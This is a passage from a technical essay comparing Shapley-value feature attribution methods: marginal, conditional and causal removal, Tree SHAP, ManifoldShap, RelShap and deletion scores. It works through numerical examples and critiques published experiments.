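Günther and colleagues conclude that such explanations are "meaningless" unless the developer guarantees that the model is simple or that its explanations are stable for similar records. That goes further than their proofs, which concern a single explanation and allow trees of any depth. An auditor can ask for thousands of explanations, and many people share the same age or the same income to the nearest thousand dollars. The paper's practical advice is still sound, because a bank that discloses the maximum depth of its decision trees lets an auditor draw conclusions that an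 attribution alone may not support.

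## Whether the causes to explain are the model's inputs or features of the world

Suppose a model estimates an employee's salary from her age, education and seniority. If a clerk changes the education field in her record to "university degree", only that input to the model changes. If she actually earns a degree, she may also win a promotion, which would change her seniority too. Researchers call explanations based on either kind of change "causal", although the two changes can lead to different predictions.

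Janzing and colleagues' argument for marginal removal applies to changes like the clerk's. Researchers who care about real changes object to both marginal and conditional removal. Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025), in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, use the salary example to show why. Marginal removal keeps the employee's education fixed and draws her seniority from the whole workforce, as if education had no effect on seniority. Conditional removal draws her seniority from people with the same education, but it also draws her age from them, even though education can't change a person's age.

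### Removing features with a causal graph

In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes and colleagues propose a value function based on real changes:

$$v(S) = E[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$$

Janzing and colleagues use the same notation, but here the do-operator acts on a person's true features. The calculation needs a *causal graph*, a diagram with an arrow from each feature to every feature it directly affects. The analyst fixes the features in S and samples the others in causal order, each from its distribution given its direct causes. Fixing a feature therefore changes its effects but not its causes. The usual Shapley formula then turns v into attributions.

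For example, if the model instead returns x₂ for the earlier pair of 0-or-1 features that always match, the attributions for the record (1, 1) must again add up to 1/2.

If X₁ causes X₂, setting X₁ to 1 makes X₂ equal 1, and v rises from 1/2 to 1. Setting X₂ to 1 also raises v to 1. Whichever feature comes first contributes 1/2 and the other contributes nothing, so each receives 1/4. If X₂ causes X₁ instead, setting X₁ to 1 has no effect on X₂ and v stays at 1/2, so all the credit goes to X₂.

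| Removal | If X₁ causes X₂ | If X₂ causes X₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | (0, 1/2) | (0, 1/2) |
| Conditional | (1/4, 1/4) | (1/4, 1/4) |
| Causal | (1/4, 1/4) | (0, 1/2) |

Both causal directions produce the same data. Conditional removal preserves the correlation in those data, but it can't show which feature is the cause.

Causal removal doesn't fully satisfy either side of the original dispute. When X₁ causes X₂, it gives credit to a feature the model doesn't use, which breaks the dummy axiom. When X₂ causes X₁, it runs the model on (1, 0), an input that never occurs. Both results make sense for someone asking about real changes, because a cause can act through its effects, and changing an effect without changing its cause can create a new combination of values.

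Few analysts know the complete graph, so Heskes and colleagues also accept a partial order, in which groups of features come before other groups. For each group, the analyst must say whether its features are correlated because of a hidden common cause or because they affect one another. Users of *shapr* must supply the same information. Parafita and colleagues' method requires the whole graph. It can explain the real outcome, such as the salary paid, as well as a model's prediction. It works only if the effect of every intervention in the calculation can be determined from the data, and hidden common causes can make that impossible.

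### Direct and indirect effects

A causal Shapley value can be split into two parts. When feature i joins the known set S, suppose we first give its value to the model while the unknown features keep their previous distribution. The resulting change is the *direct effect*. We then let the unknown features respond to the new value, which gives the *indirect effect*:

$$\text{direct} = E[f(x_{S \cup i}, X_{rest}) \mid do(X_S = x_S)] - v(S)$$

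$$\text{indirect} = v(S \cup i) - E[f(x_{S \cup i}, X_{rest}) \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$$

Marginal removal captures only direct effects, because the features it fills in never respond to the known ones.

The earlier treatment example shows how the two can act in opposite directions. The model predicted a risk of death of 0.8 for a severely ill patient who received intensive treatment, compared with an average of 0.5. Suppose doctors choose treatment according to severity, and nothing else links the two. Setting severity to "severe" raises the average prediction to 0.85 if treatments stay as they were. But 90 percent of severely ill patients receive intensive treatment, and changing treatments to match lowers the average prediction to 0.81.

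If we already know the treatment, severity adds 0.35 directly and nothing through treatment. Averaged over the two orders, severity has a direct effect of 0.35 and an indirect effect of −0.02, for a total of 0.33. Treatment receives −0.03, whereas its conditional value was +0.11.

Heskes and colleagues tried the method on a model that predicted daily bike rentals in Washington, D.C. They compared October 10 and December 3, 2012. The temperature was about 13°C on both days, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. The marginal values were nearly the same for both days and gave most of the credit to temperature. The causal values, computed with season as a cause of the weather, also gave credit to season and differed between the two days, because 13°C is low for October but high for December.

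Heskes and colleagues argue that people naturally explain events by comparing them with what is normal. Such a comparison would suit a manager wondering why a December day looks so busy. But the model received almost the same temperature on both days, and the marginal values correctly show that it relied mostly on temperature. The example doesn't show which explanation users would find more helpful, and Heskes and colleagues call for user studies to find out.

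### Putting causes before effects

*Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) adds causal knowledge to Shapley values by averaging only over feature orders in which known causes come before their effects. The method keeps the conditional value function. It drops the symmetry axiom for v but keeps the other Shapley axioms. It requires only a partial order, so knowing a single cause and its effect is enough to apply it.

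In the example of two matching features, the asymmetric values are (1/2, 0) if X₁ causes X₂ and (0, 1/2) if X₂ causes X₁. The root cause receives all the credit, even if the model doesn't use it.

Frye, Rowat and Feige applied this to a neural network that predicted income from census data, placing age, sex, native country and race before eight other features, such as education and marital status. Sex had a fairly small conditional value but the largest asymmetric value, about 3 percent of the model's accuracy. They attribute this to the effect of sex on features such as occupation and working hours. But because the value function is still conditional, it counts every correlation between sex and the eight later features as an effect of sex, including any that arose only because married men were more likely than married women to appear in the survey.

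Reversing the order gives a test for discrimination. In a fair version of simulated college admissions, men did better than women only because most women applied to a more competitive department. In an unfair version, unrecorded referrals also favored men. When department came before gender in the order, gender's asymmetric value was about zero in the fair version and positive in the unfair one.

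Marginal removal would probably also have distinguished the two cases, since a network that learned the fair rule would barely use gender. The asymmetric test would be more useful if the model inferred gender from another feature, because marginal removal would then give gender an attribution of zero. However, the auditor has to decide that choice of department is an acceptable reason for unequal admissions.

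### The causal assumptions behind the standard methods

Ilya Rozenfeld argues in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* that analysts who leave out the causal graph still make causal assumptions. He shows that, for two features, the conditional Shapley values are the average of the values for the two possible causal directions. The treatment example illustrates this:

| Asymmetric values | Severity | Treatment |
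|---|---|---|
| If severity affects treatment | 0.31 | −0.01 |
| If treatment affects severity | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| Average, equal to the conditional values | 0.19 | 0.11 |

Rozenfeld concludes that conditional removal turns a correlation into causal effects in both directions. But the conditional Shapley values equal the average of the two asymmetric values by definition, because the Shapley value averages over both orders and each asymmetric value uses only one. Someone learning the two facts in a random order would get the same average without believing that either causes the other. Heskes and colleagues' causal values do not average to the conditional Shapley values. They are (0.33, −0.03) in one direction and (0.21, 0.09) in the other, which average to (0.27, 0.03).

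Heskes and colleagues identify different assumptions under which the marginal and conditional methods give correct causal values. Their example is a model that predicts hours of sleep from obesity and sleep apnea, a disorder that interrupts breathing. If the two conditions are correlated only because of a shared genetic cause, changing one won't change the other, so the causal values equal the marginal ones. If each condition affects the other, the causal values equal the conditional ones.

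So marginal values can be right even for someone who wants to know about real changes to the features, if hidden common causes explain all the correlations. When one feature affects another, as with age and education, marginal values leave out part of the effect.

### Setting one arrow at a time

A causal graph may contain several paths from a feature to the prediction. For example, severity affects the predicted risk both directly and through treatment. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose DAG-SHAP in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*. The method sets the value that passes along each arrow separately, then averages each arrow's contribution over orders in which the arrows into a feature come before the arrows out of it. A feature's attribution is the sum of these averages for its outgoing arrows.

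| Arrow | Contribution to the patient's predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Severity to model | 0.35 |
| Severity to treatment | −0.04 |
| Treatment to model | −0.01 |

The totals are 0.31 for severity and −0.01 for treatment, the same as the asymmetric values. They match because the model adds the effects of severity and treatment. When features interact, the two methods can differ, because in edge intervention a cause's direct arrow to the model can come after its effect's arrow. The cause can then share the credit for the interaction.

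Sun and colleagues motivate the method with a model that returns the larger of two numbers, x₁ and x₂. They draw x₁ uniformly from 0 to 1 and set x₂ to x₁ plus a second, independent draw from the same range. For the record (1, 2), they report causal Shapley values of (3/4, 5/4) and edge-intervention values of (3/2, 1/2). They prefer the edge-intervention values because x₁ also contributes to x₂.

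However, their calculation starts from an output of zero, whereas their general definition starts from the model's average output, which is 1 here. With a starting point of 1, the causal values are (1/4, 3/4) and the edge values are (1/2, 1/2). The equal split is sensible, since the output is the sum of two independent draws and both are at their maximum. Edge intervention does separate what x₂ inherited from what it added, but x₁ shouldn't get more credit than x₂.

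They also measured how far each method's attributions were from a benchmark. On simulated data, edge intervention had an average error of 6.84, compared with 19.80 for marginal removal, the next best. But they built the benchmark by splitting each cause into copies, one for each outgoing arrow, and calculating asymmetric values for the copies. Setting a copy does the same thing as setting an arrow, so the benchmark nearly repeats the definition of edge intervention. Like Janzing and colleagues' experiments, the comparison mostly measures how much the definitions differ.

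Edge intervention also requires more causal knowledge than the asymmetric method, because the analyst must specify every arrow between the features.

### When a change to the model reveals a real cause

An analyst without a causal graph can still change an input and see how the output changes. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, study when this reveals a cause in the world. They switch a yes-or-no feature from 0 to 1 in every record, keep the other features fixed, and average the change in the prediction. By this measure, ice cream sales could have a large effect in a model that predicts drownings, even though they don't cause drownings.

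They prove that a nonzero average identifies a direct cause of the outcome if the data include all the relevant variables and no feature is an effect of the outcome, as a symptom is of a disease. The dependencies in the data must also match those implied by the causal graph, and the model must have learned the true probabilities exactly. The analyst doesn't need to know how the features affect one another. This helps in genetics, where biologists know that gene activity affects protein production but often don't know which genes affect which others.

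Real models often fail these conditions. The random forest in Hooker and Mentch's simulation relied on a feature that had no effect on the outcome, because the forest hadn't learned the true relationship exactly. The effects of a real cause can also cancel out in the average, if it raises the outcome for half of the people and lowers it equally for the rest. The theorem doesn't seem to account for this case.

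Missing variables are another problem. If nobody recorded the temperature, ice cream sales would stand in for it in the drowning model. Cheng and colleagues accept such a proxy as a substitute for the missing cause. This substitution is reasonable for checking whether a model has learned something sensible, but it would mislead someone deciding what to change. They say the method can't support a causal reading at all if a missing cause has no recorded cause or effect of its own.

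### When the graph is wrong

Reversing an arrow can change the sign of an attribution. If an analyst wrongly assumed that treatment affects severity, treatment's causal value would change from −0.03 to +0.09. Its asymmetric and edge-intervention values would both change from −0.01 to +0.23. By each method, intensive treatment would then appear to raise the predicted risk, although the model lowers the risk for patients who receive it.

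Adding an unnecessary arrow affects the methods differently. Heskes and colleagues illustrate this with a model that returns 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The inputs are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the analyst draws an arrow from x₁ to x₂ anyway. For a record where the output is 1, the attributions are:

| Method | No arrow | Unnecessary arrow |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | (1/4, 1/4) | (1/4, 1/4) |
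| Edge intervention | (1/4, 1/4) | (1/6, 1/3) |
| Asymmetric | (1/4, 1/4) | (0, 1/2) |

Knowing only one input reveals nothing about the output, so whichever input is added second gets all the credit. The asymmetric method always adds x₂ second, and edge intervention does so in two of the three orders it allows. The causal method still uses both orders, and it correctly finds that setting x₁ has no effect on x₂.

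Some sensitivity to the graph is desirable. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026), which also restricts the order of features, points out that a method should respond when a change to the graph substantially alters which features can come first.

An approximate causal graph can still be useful. In *Causal Integrated Gradients*, Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026) adapted a method that adds up a model's responses along a path from a reference input to the actual one. They made the path follow a causal graph, so that credit for a gene's effect could go to the proteins that regulate it. On real data about how cells respond to interferon-β, an immune signal, their method used only an approximate graph but ranked the relevant regulators higher than two methods that used no graph.

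Analysts can also try to learn the causal structure from data, as *Causal SHAP* (2025) does. But Frye, Rowat and Feige warn that methods for this vary widely in quality, and that if two features always match, no amount of data could show which causes the other. They advise having an expert check any causal assumption before using it. Analysts can't detect a mistake from the attributions, because these add up to the same total whichever causal direction is assumed.

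## Whether conditional removal can be estimated well enough

Marginal removal needs only a table of past records, because any row can supply the missing values. For conditional removal, the analyst has to know how the missing features vary among people who share the known ones, and this differs for every set of known features. Ten features give 1,022 sets that are neither empty nor complete. The 28 features in Aas and colleagues' mortgage model give about 268 million.

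Methods such as Kernel SHAP sample only some of these feature sets, but each sampled set still needs its own conditional distribution. Real data rarely contain enough matching records to estimate this distribution directly, so the analyst has to fit a model of the features. The explanation then depends on both the model that made the prediction and the model that fills in the missing values.

A mistake in the second model changes the explanation without any warning. In the earlier example f = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, an analyst who estimates the correlation between x₂ and x₃ as 0.5 when it is 0.9 reports 2.25 for x₂ instead of 2.45. The attributions still add up to 6, so checking the total doesn't catch the error.

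### Formulas and similar records

The easiest case is a joint normal distribution, where one set of means μ and one covariance matrix Σ give every conditional distribution. If S is the set of known features and R the set of missing ones, the missing features are again normal, with this mean and covariance:

$$\mu_{R|S} = \mu_R + \Sigma_{RS}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}(x_S - \mu_S)$$

$$\Sigma_{R|S} = \Sigma_{RR} - \Sigma_{RS}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\,\Sigma_{SR}$$

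The first formula shifts the means of the missing features according to how far the known features are from their own means, and the second reduces the missing features' variance. In the three-feature example, learning that x₂ = 1 moves the mean of x₃ from 0 to 0.9 and cuts its variance from 1 to 0.19.

These formulas can only use correlations, so they miss any other kind of dependence. In the earlier case, x₁ is equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2, and x₂ = x₁², so the correlation is zero. Suppose a model returns x₂ and the record is (2, 4). Because x₁ determines x₂, the correct conditional attributions are (0.75, 0.75). The normal formula treats the features as independent and gives (0, 1.5), which is the marginal answer.

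Aas and colleagues also tried a Gaussian copula, which converts each feature's ranks into normal scores, applies the same formulas to them, and converts the results back to the original scale. This preserves the shape of a skewed feature such as income, but the copula would still miss the relationship x₂ = x₁², because the scores, like the original values, are uncorrelated. Even on skewed data, it can do worse than the plain normal formula. In the earlier test with ten skewed features, its average error was 0.526, compared with 0.377 for the normal formula.

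Their third method assumes no particular distribution. It gives each past record a weight based on how closely its known features match those of the record being explained:

$$w = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

D is a distance that accounts for the features' variances and correlations. The bandwidth, σ, sets how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows. The analyst writes the known values into the nearby records, runs the model on them and takes the weighted average. The method still splices records, but only similar ones. With a very large σ, every record gets the same weight and the method becomes marginal removal.

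Close matches quickly become rare as the number of known features grows. Suppose an analyst has 2,000 records with normally distributed features and is explaining a prediction for someone with average values. Aas and colleagues often set σ to 0.1. With one known feature, about 160 records lie within that distance. With five, the expected number is about 0.06, so there are usually none, and the average depends on the few nearest records. A larger σ would include more records, but they would be less like the person.

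Aas and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulations. Weighting similar records worked very well when few features were known, but the normal formula or the copula worked better when many were. They therefore combined approaches, weighting records when up to three features were known and using the normal formula otherwise. In the test with ten skewed features, the combination had an error of 0.199, compared with 0.307 for weighting alone.

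No method was best in every case. The normal formula was generally best for normal features, while weighting was best when the features formed two separate clusters. For the mortgage data, Aas and colleagues chose the combined method because it had performed best in a simulation they designed to resemble those data. That is a sensible way to choose, but they couldn't check the result on real customers.

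### Training a network to fill the gaps

Frye and colleagues wanted methods that would work on more complex data, and trained neural networks in two ways. Their first method uses a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress each record into a few hidden numbers z and to generate records from such numbers. They added a masked encoder, a second network that sees only the known features and tries to produce the same distribution over z as the encoder that sees the whole record. To fill in the missing features, one draws z from the masked encoder r and then generates a record from z:

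$$\hat p(x' \mid x_S) = \int p(x' \mid z)\; r(z \mid x_S)\; dz$$

Their second method, the network g mentioned earlier, doesn't model the features at all. It learns to predict f(x) from the known features by minimizing the average of

$$\big(f(x) - g(x_S)\big)^2$$

over real records and randomly chosen sets S. The best possible g is the conditional value function, since an average minimizes squared error.

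The same quantity, measured on records the networks have not seen, shows how well any estimate of v(S) works. These are Frye and colleagues' results:

| Data | Marginal removal | Autoencoder | Direct regression | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 | 0.0436 |
| Abalone | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 | unknown |
| Census income | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 | unknown |
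| Handwritten digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 | unknown |

Even a perfect v(S) would have some error, because the known features don't fully determine the output. The drug survey has only ten yes-or-no features, so Frye and colleagues could calculate this minimum error from matching records. Subtracting the minimum leaves the error from misestimating v(S), which is 0.0005 for direct regression, 0.0100 for the autoencoder and 0.0198 for marginal removal. The square roots of these figures give a typical error in v(S) of about 2 percentage points for regression, 10 for the autoencoder and 14 for marginal removal.

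Direct regression estimated conditional removal very well on the drug survey, while the autoencoder removed only about half of the excess error. For the other datasets the minimum error is unknown, so an analyst can tell which estimate is better but not whether it is good enough. On the census data, regression reached an error of 0.0250, so the minimum can be no higher than that, and the autoencoder removed at most about half of the excess. Frye and colleagues nevertheless used the autoencoder for their census test of whether a network could hide its dependence on sex.

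Direct regression also runs the original model only on real records, which I think matters more than its lower error. The other estimators run it on generated or spliced records, some of which will be unrealistic. For example, the earlier model h_c with c = 10 behaves normally on real records, where x₁ and x₂ always match, but returns −10 at (0, 1). If we know only that x₂ = 1, the correct conditional v is 1, but an estimator that 5 percent of the time wrongly fills in x₁ = 0 gives 0.45. Estimated conditional removal can therefore depend on the model's behavior on unrealistic records, which exact conditional removal would ignore.

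The drawback is that the analyst has to train a new g for every model, whereas one autoencoder can serve many models trained on the same data. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* argues that training g is harder than training the original model. This seems right for data with many features, because g has to make good predictions from any subset of them.

### How long it takes

Frye and colleagues report that direct regression was also faster once trained, needing roughly a tenth as many model evaluations as the autoencoder for the same precision. Aas and colleagues' slowest step was choosing the bandwidth σ. Fixing it at 0.1 made their combined method as fast as Kernel SHAP, which uses marginal removal.

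Conditional removal can be slow even for a linear model with normally distributed features, where no network is needed. The exact calculation that Chen and colleagues derived takes time proportional to n³2ⁿ for n features. They put the slow part into two matrices that depend on how the features are related but not on the person whose prediction is being explained, so an analyst has to calculate them only once. With 1,000 genes, they still had to approximate the matrices by sampling, and stronger correlations made such estimates converge more slowly.

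Estimating the matrices from 1,000 samples took 6 hours on a 2018 MacBook Pro. Tuning and fitting an Elastic Net took seconds, and its marginal values identified the causal genes about as well as conditional removal did. This comparison slightly overstates the time conditional removal needs, because the same matrices would also work for any other linear model of those genes. But a researcher who needs only one ranking has little reason to wait 6 hours.

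### Tree SHAP

Tree SHAP seems to avoid these problems, because a decision tree already contains some information about how features are related. The original, path-dependent version sends a record down the tree. It follows the matching branch when the tree splits on a known feature, but when the feature is unknown, it follows both branches and weights each by the number of training records that went that way.

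Those weights reflect only the known features that appear higher up on the same path. In the earlier treatment example, suppose the tree splits on severity first and treatment second. If we know the patient is severely ill, the method follows that branch, where 90 percent of the training records received intensive treatment. The expected risk is 0.81, as in conditional removal. If we know only that the patient received intensive treatment, the method reaches the severity split first and weights both branches equally, which gives 0.45, as in marginal removal.

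A tree that splits on treatment first computes exactly the same predictions but reverses this pattern. The attributions for the severely ill patient who received intensive treatment are:

| Method | Severity | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.35 | −0.05 |
| Tree SHAP, severity split first | 0.33 | −0.03 |
| Tree SHAP, treatment split first | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Conditional | 0.19 | 0.11 |

The sign of the treatment attribution depends on the order of the splits, which affects neither the model's output nor the data. This dependence is therefore hard to defend whether explanations should be true to the model or true to the data. The two Tree SHAP rows match the causal Shapley values for the two possible causal directions, but a learning algorithm chooses splits to improve prediction, not to reflect which feature causes the other.

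Frye and colleagues' comparison on the drug survey already showed that path-dependent Tree SHAP is not conditional removal. In Aas and colleagues' test with ten skewed features, Tree SHAP's error was 1.181, almost the same as Kernel SHAP's 1.182. It did worse than Kernel SHAP in some tests with strong dependence, though Aas and colleagues had expected it to handle dependence better.

SHAP's tree explainer kept the path-dependent version as a setting after the switch to marginal removal that Janzing and colleagues noted, and Frye and colleagues used that version for their comparison. Researchers who report "Tree SHAP values" therefore need to say which setting produced them.

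### Discarding unrealistic fills

*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* proposes a compromise called ManifoldShap, which intervenes on features but leaves out any completed record that falls outside a region Z where real data lie:

$$v(S) = E[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S),\, X \in Z] = \frac{E[f(X)\,\mathbf{1}(X \in Z) \mid do(X_S = x_S)]}{P(X \in Z \mid do(X_S = x_S))}$$

The indicator **1**(X ∈ Z) is 1 for a record inside Z and 0 otherwise. When the intervention is on the model's input fields, the analyst fills the missing features as in marginal removal, discards any unrealistic records that result, and averages the model's output over the rest. To identify unrealistic records, the analyst can train a classifier to tell real records from scrambled ones, or estimate the data's density across the input space and let Z be the densest region that holds, say, 99.9 percent of the data.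 Both methods still need a second model, but it only has to separate realistic whole records from unrealistic ones and does not need a separate distribution for every set of known features.

The main experiment used two normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.85 and a model that returned x₁. The researchers then added 5x₂ to the model's output outside Z, which left its error on the test data at zero. They counted how often each method gave x₂ more credit than x₁ across 500 records.

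| Method | Original model | Changed model |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0% | more than 50% |
| ManifoldShap | 4% | about 10% |
| Conditional | more than 30% | not stated |

The result for marginal removal shows how much it can depend on inputs that hardly ever occur. The result for conditional removal is less informative, because its exact value for the original model, 32 percent, follows from the correlation alone and counts as an error only if the original model's marginal values are the right answer. ManifoldShap's result rose from 4 to 10 percent. It would have stayed the same if the method had discarded every record from the changed region, so the method's estimate of the boundary was probably a little off.

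A second experiment used records of criminal defendants and crime data from US communities. The model used only race for records inside Z, and only two invented columns for records outside it. ManifoldShap ranked race first for most records and never ranked an invented column first. Both marginal and conditional removal ranked an invented column first more often than race. However, the model switched from race to the invented columns at the boundary of the same region Z that ManifoldShap uses. This made ManifoldShap's task easier than it would be in a real audit, where someone trying to deceive the auditor would choose their own boundary.

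ManifoldShap also loses some guarantees. A feature that the model ignores is guaranteed zero attribution only if its value never affects whether a record counts as realistic. That condition usually fails when features are strongly dependent, which is when the method is most needed. If x₂ always copies x₁ and the model returns x₁, the only realistic record with x₂ = 1 is (1, 1), so the attributions are (1/4, 1/4), as in conditional removal. Two features with the same role in the model are guaranteed equal credit only if swapping their values also never changes whether a record is in Z. The attributions add up to f(x) minus the average output inside Z, rather than over all the data, although the two averages are normally close.

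The choice of Z can change ManifoldShap's answer substantially. In the treatment example, the two unusual combinations of severity and treatment each make up 5 percent of patients. If Z has to hold more than 90 percent of the data, it includes both, and ManifoldShap gives the marginal answer of (0.35, −0.05). If 90 percent is enough, Z leaves both out, and the answer becomes (0.15, 0.15). Neither matches the conditional answer of (0.19, 0.11), because ManifoldShap doesn't weight the remaining records by how often they occur with the known features.

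With this method, we therefore answer a third question, how the output responds to an input when we consider only realistic combinations. This is useful for an auditor who suspects that someone has tampered with a model. But the hospital in the earlier example could not use it to detect a broken field, since (1, 0) lies outside Z, and it does not measure how much information a feature carries.

### Discarding impossible fills

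Sometimes a database has exact rules about which records are possible, so nobody needs to estimate which are realistic. *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) uses these rules to restrict the values that replace removed features. One common kind of rule is a functional dependency, where one column determines another. If a lender's database assigns every age to a life stage, a 35-year-old must be "middle", and a record that combines age 35 with "older" is impossible. RelShap also enforces limits on individual values and rules out combinations that can't occur together. It takes the rules from the database's design, the query that produced the table, and patterns in the data. By default, it fills in missing features as marginal removal does, but allows only records that satisfy the rules.

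Lee and colleagues tested it on a model with two features, age and life stage. On valid records the output was 1 for anyone over 50 and 0 for everyone else. On invalid records they added an arbitrary amount that depended on life stage, and made it larger in steps. They measured how often each method evaluated the model on a combination that broke the rule:

| Method | Invalid combinations |
|---|---|
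| Kernel SHAP | 31.8% |
| ManifoldShap | 5.1% |
| Estimated conditional removal | 4.8% |
| RelShap | 0% |

As the added amount grew, Kernel SHAP assigned more importance to life stage. Estimated conditional removal and ManifoldShap changed less, but still ranked life stage first for a substantial share of people. RelShap always ranked age first.

In this test, RelShap's definition is the same as exact conditional removal, so RelShap's better result is not evidence against exact conditional removal. Given an age, both fill in the only possible life stage, and given a life stage, both draw from the ages of people in that stage. Exact conditional removal would never have evaluated an invalid record either, and would never have given life stage more credit than age. The method that failed only estimated conditional removal, and an error rate below 5 percent was enough to change which feature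 ranked first for many people.

RelShap's advantage comes from having the exact rule, so it can't help where the dependence is only statistical. A table of heights and weights has no rule against a man who is 190 cm tall and weighs 6 kg, unless someone writes one. In the example with a correlation of 0.9 between x₂ and x₃, RelShap would find no rule and give the marginal values (1, 2, 3).

The method also has an optional mode that traces each row back to the original tables, which can give a feature too much credit. In Lee and colleagues' example, only one applicant is 35, so age identifies the person, and RelShap also fills in the applicant's employment and total transactions. Learning the age first then raises v all the way to the final prediction, and the other features add nothing. Age gets this credit because no one else in the table is 35, so the credit is a poor measure of how age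 relates to the prediction.

Lee and colleagues found that, on average across nine datasets, 64 to 93 percent of the feature sets evaluated by standard methods broke at least one rule, depending on the method and which rules were counted. Enforcing the rules often changed the ranking of features more than expected by chance. The researchers call these changes meaningful corrections, but real data have no known correct ranking to compare against, and they acknowledge that they haven't tested whether people find the new explanations better.

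RelShap comes closer than ManifoldShap to satisfying both sides. It removes the impossible inputs that supporters of conditional removal object to most, but keeps the rare but possible ones that an auditor may want to examine. Supporters of marginal removal would still object that it can credit an unused feature, since learning that someone is "older" narrows down their age. RelShap also depends on the rules being right. In a small table, one column may appear to determine another only because few people share the same value, and Lee and colleagues warn that such a false rule would carry over into the explanations.

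## What a deletion score means under each view

If N is the set of all features and R contains the ones an explanation ranks highest, the explanation's deletion score is

$$D(R) = f(x) - v(N \setminus R)$$

A deletion score is the model's output for the complete record minus its expected output when only the remaining features are known. That expected output depends on how the missing values are filled in, so the meaning of the score does too.

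Analysts average D over many records and several sizes of R. For text classifiers, *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) averages the fall in the model's confidence after removing 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of the words.

When R contains a single feature, D is itself an attribution method called leave-one-out. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* that a deletion test measures how similar two attribution methods are. They could make any of three methods win by changing what replaced the deleted features. Chen and colleagues' loan test had the same weakness, because it replaced features in a way that suited marginal attributions.

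### One family of models, three fills

The earlier models h_c(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + c(x₁ − x₂) show how much depends on the fill. The two inputs are always equal in real records, so c never affects a real output. For the record (1, 1), the output is 1 and the deletion scores are:

| Removed | Marginal fill | Zero fill | Conditional fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | (1 + c)/2 | 1 + c | 0 |
| x₂ | −c/2 | −c | 0 |
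| both | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |

The marginal scores follow from the values of v found earlier. When we remove x₁, half of the marginal fills put back a 1 and change nothing. Zero fill always enters a 0, so the fall is twice as large as under marginal fill. Conditional fill always restores the 1 we removed, because x₁ must be 1 when x₂ = 1.

With c = 10, removing x₁ therefore lowers the output by 5.5, 11 or 0. All three numbers are correct. The first two measure how the program responds to inputs on which x₁ and x₂ differ, and the last measures how well x₂ can replace x₁ on real records.

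### A feature the model uses can score zero

With c = 0, the model returns x₁ and ignores x₂. Conditional deletion still gives x₁ a score of zero, because x₂ carries the same information. Removing both inputs lowers the output by 1/2. An analyst who removed features only one at a time could wrongly conclude that the model uses neither.

This is almost the reverse of the usual complaint about conditional Shapley values, which is that they give credit to features the model ignores. Conditional deletion never does that, because if the model ignores every feature in R, the remaining features determine its output and D(R) is zero. The two results differ because deleting one feature measures only what it contributes when it is added last. In this example that contribution is zero, and the conditional Shapley values of 1/4 come entirely from the orders in which an input is added first.

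Conditional deletion also gives the same scores to a correct explanation of this model and an incorrect one. Suppose one explanation ranks x₁ first and another ranks x₂ first. Under conditional fill, both score 0 after one removal and 1/2 after two. Under marginal fill, the correct ranking scores 1/2 after one removal, while the incorrect one scores 0 until the second.

The same thing happens with real images. *Explaining by Removing* reports an experiment on a handwritten 4, using a second network to approximate conditional removal. Removing one pixel at a time had almost no effect on the model, so the resulting map was mostly noise. According to the paper, this is likely because pixels are strongly correlated, so the remaining pixels make up for the missing one. Shapley values based on the same second network gave a much clearer map.

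One remedy is to also measure *sufficiency*, which is how far the output falls when the analyst keeps only the chosen features and removes the rest. Under conditional fill, keeping either x₁ or x₂ alone leaves the expected output at 1, so each input is sufficient but neither is necessary. Reporting both scores would reveal this redundancy, but it can also make it harder to choose between explanations. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that the two scores can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

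Marginal deletion can also miss a feature the model uses, if the redundancy is in the model rather than in the data. Shanklin and colleagues describe a lender's model that adds a penalty if either of two factors is bad. When both are bad for an applicant, replacing one with any other value leaves the penalty in place. Each factor therefore scores zero when deleted alone, although the model uses both.

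### A fixed fill needs a reason

Filling deleted features with zeros makes an assumption about the data. *Explaining by Removing* works out which data distribution each kind of fill would be right for. Zero fill is the correct conditional removal only for an imaginary dataset in which every feature is always zero. Blurring part of an image doesn't meet the paper's definition of removal, because the blurred patch still depends on the pixels it replaced.

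Zero fill also gives a score of zero to any feature that was already zero. In MNIST, the empty space at the top of a 4 helps distinguish it from a 9, but replacing those black pixels with black pixels changes nothing, so they score zero.

A fixed value makes more sense when someone cares about a particular comparison. For example, US lenders who refuse credit must tell the applicant the principal reasons. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the natural comparison is with an applicant who only just qualified, because the notice should explain why the lender refused the loan instead of approving it. The official guidance gives a similar example, comparing the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score.

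They also describe a case where deletion and Shapley values would give the applicant different reasons. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to the log odds of default, but neither adds anything without the other. Past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley value splits the joint effect into 2 and 2, so a notice with room for two reasons would list delinquency and inquiries. But replacing either the credit history or the credit use alone would lower the log odds by 4. An applicant who received that notice would have no reason to check either of those two entries for a mistake.

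Deletion scores are better for finding such mistakes. But they can't be shares of the decision, because they add up to 13.5 and the whole difference is 9.5.

### The objection that a fall has two causes

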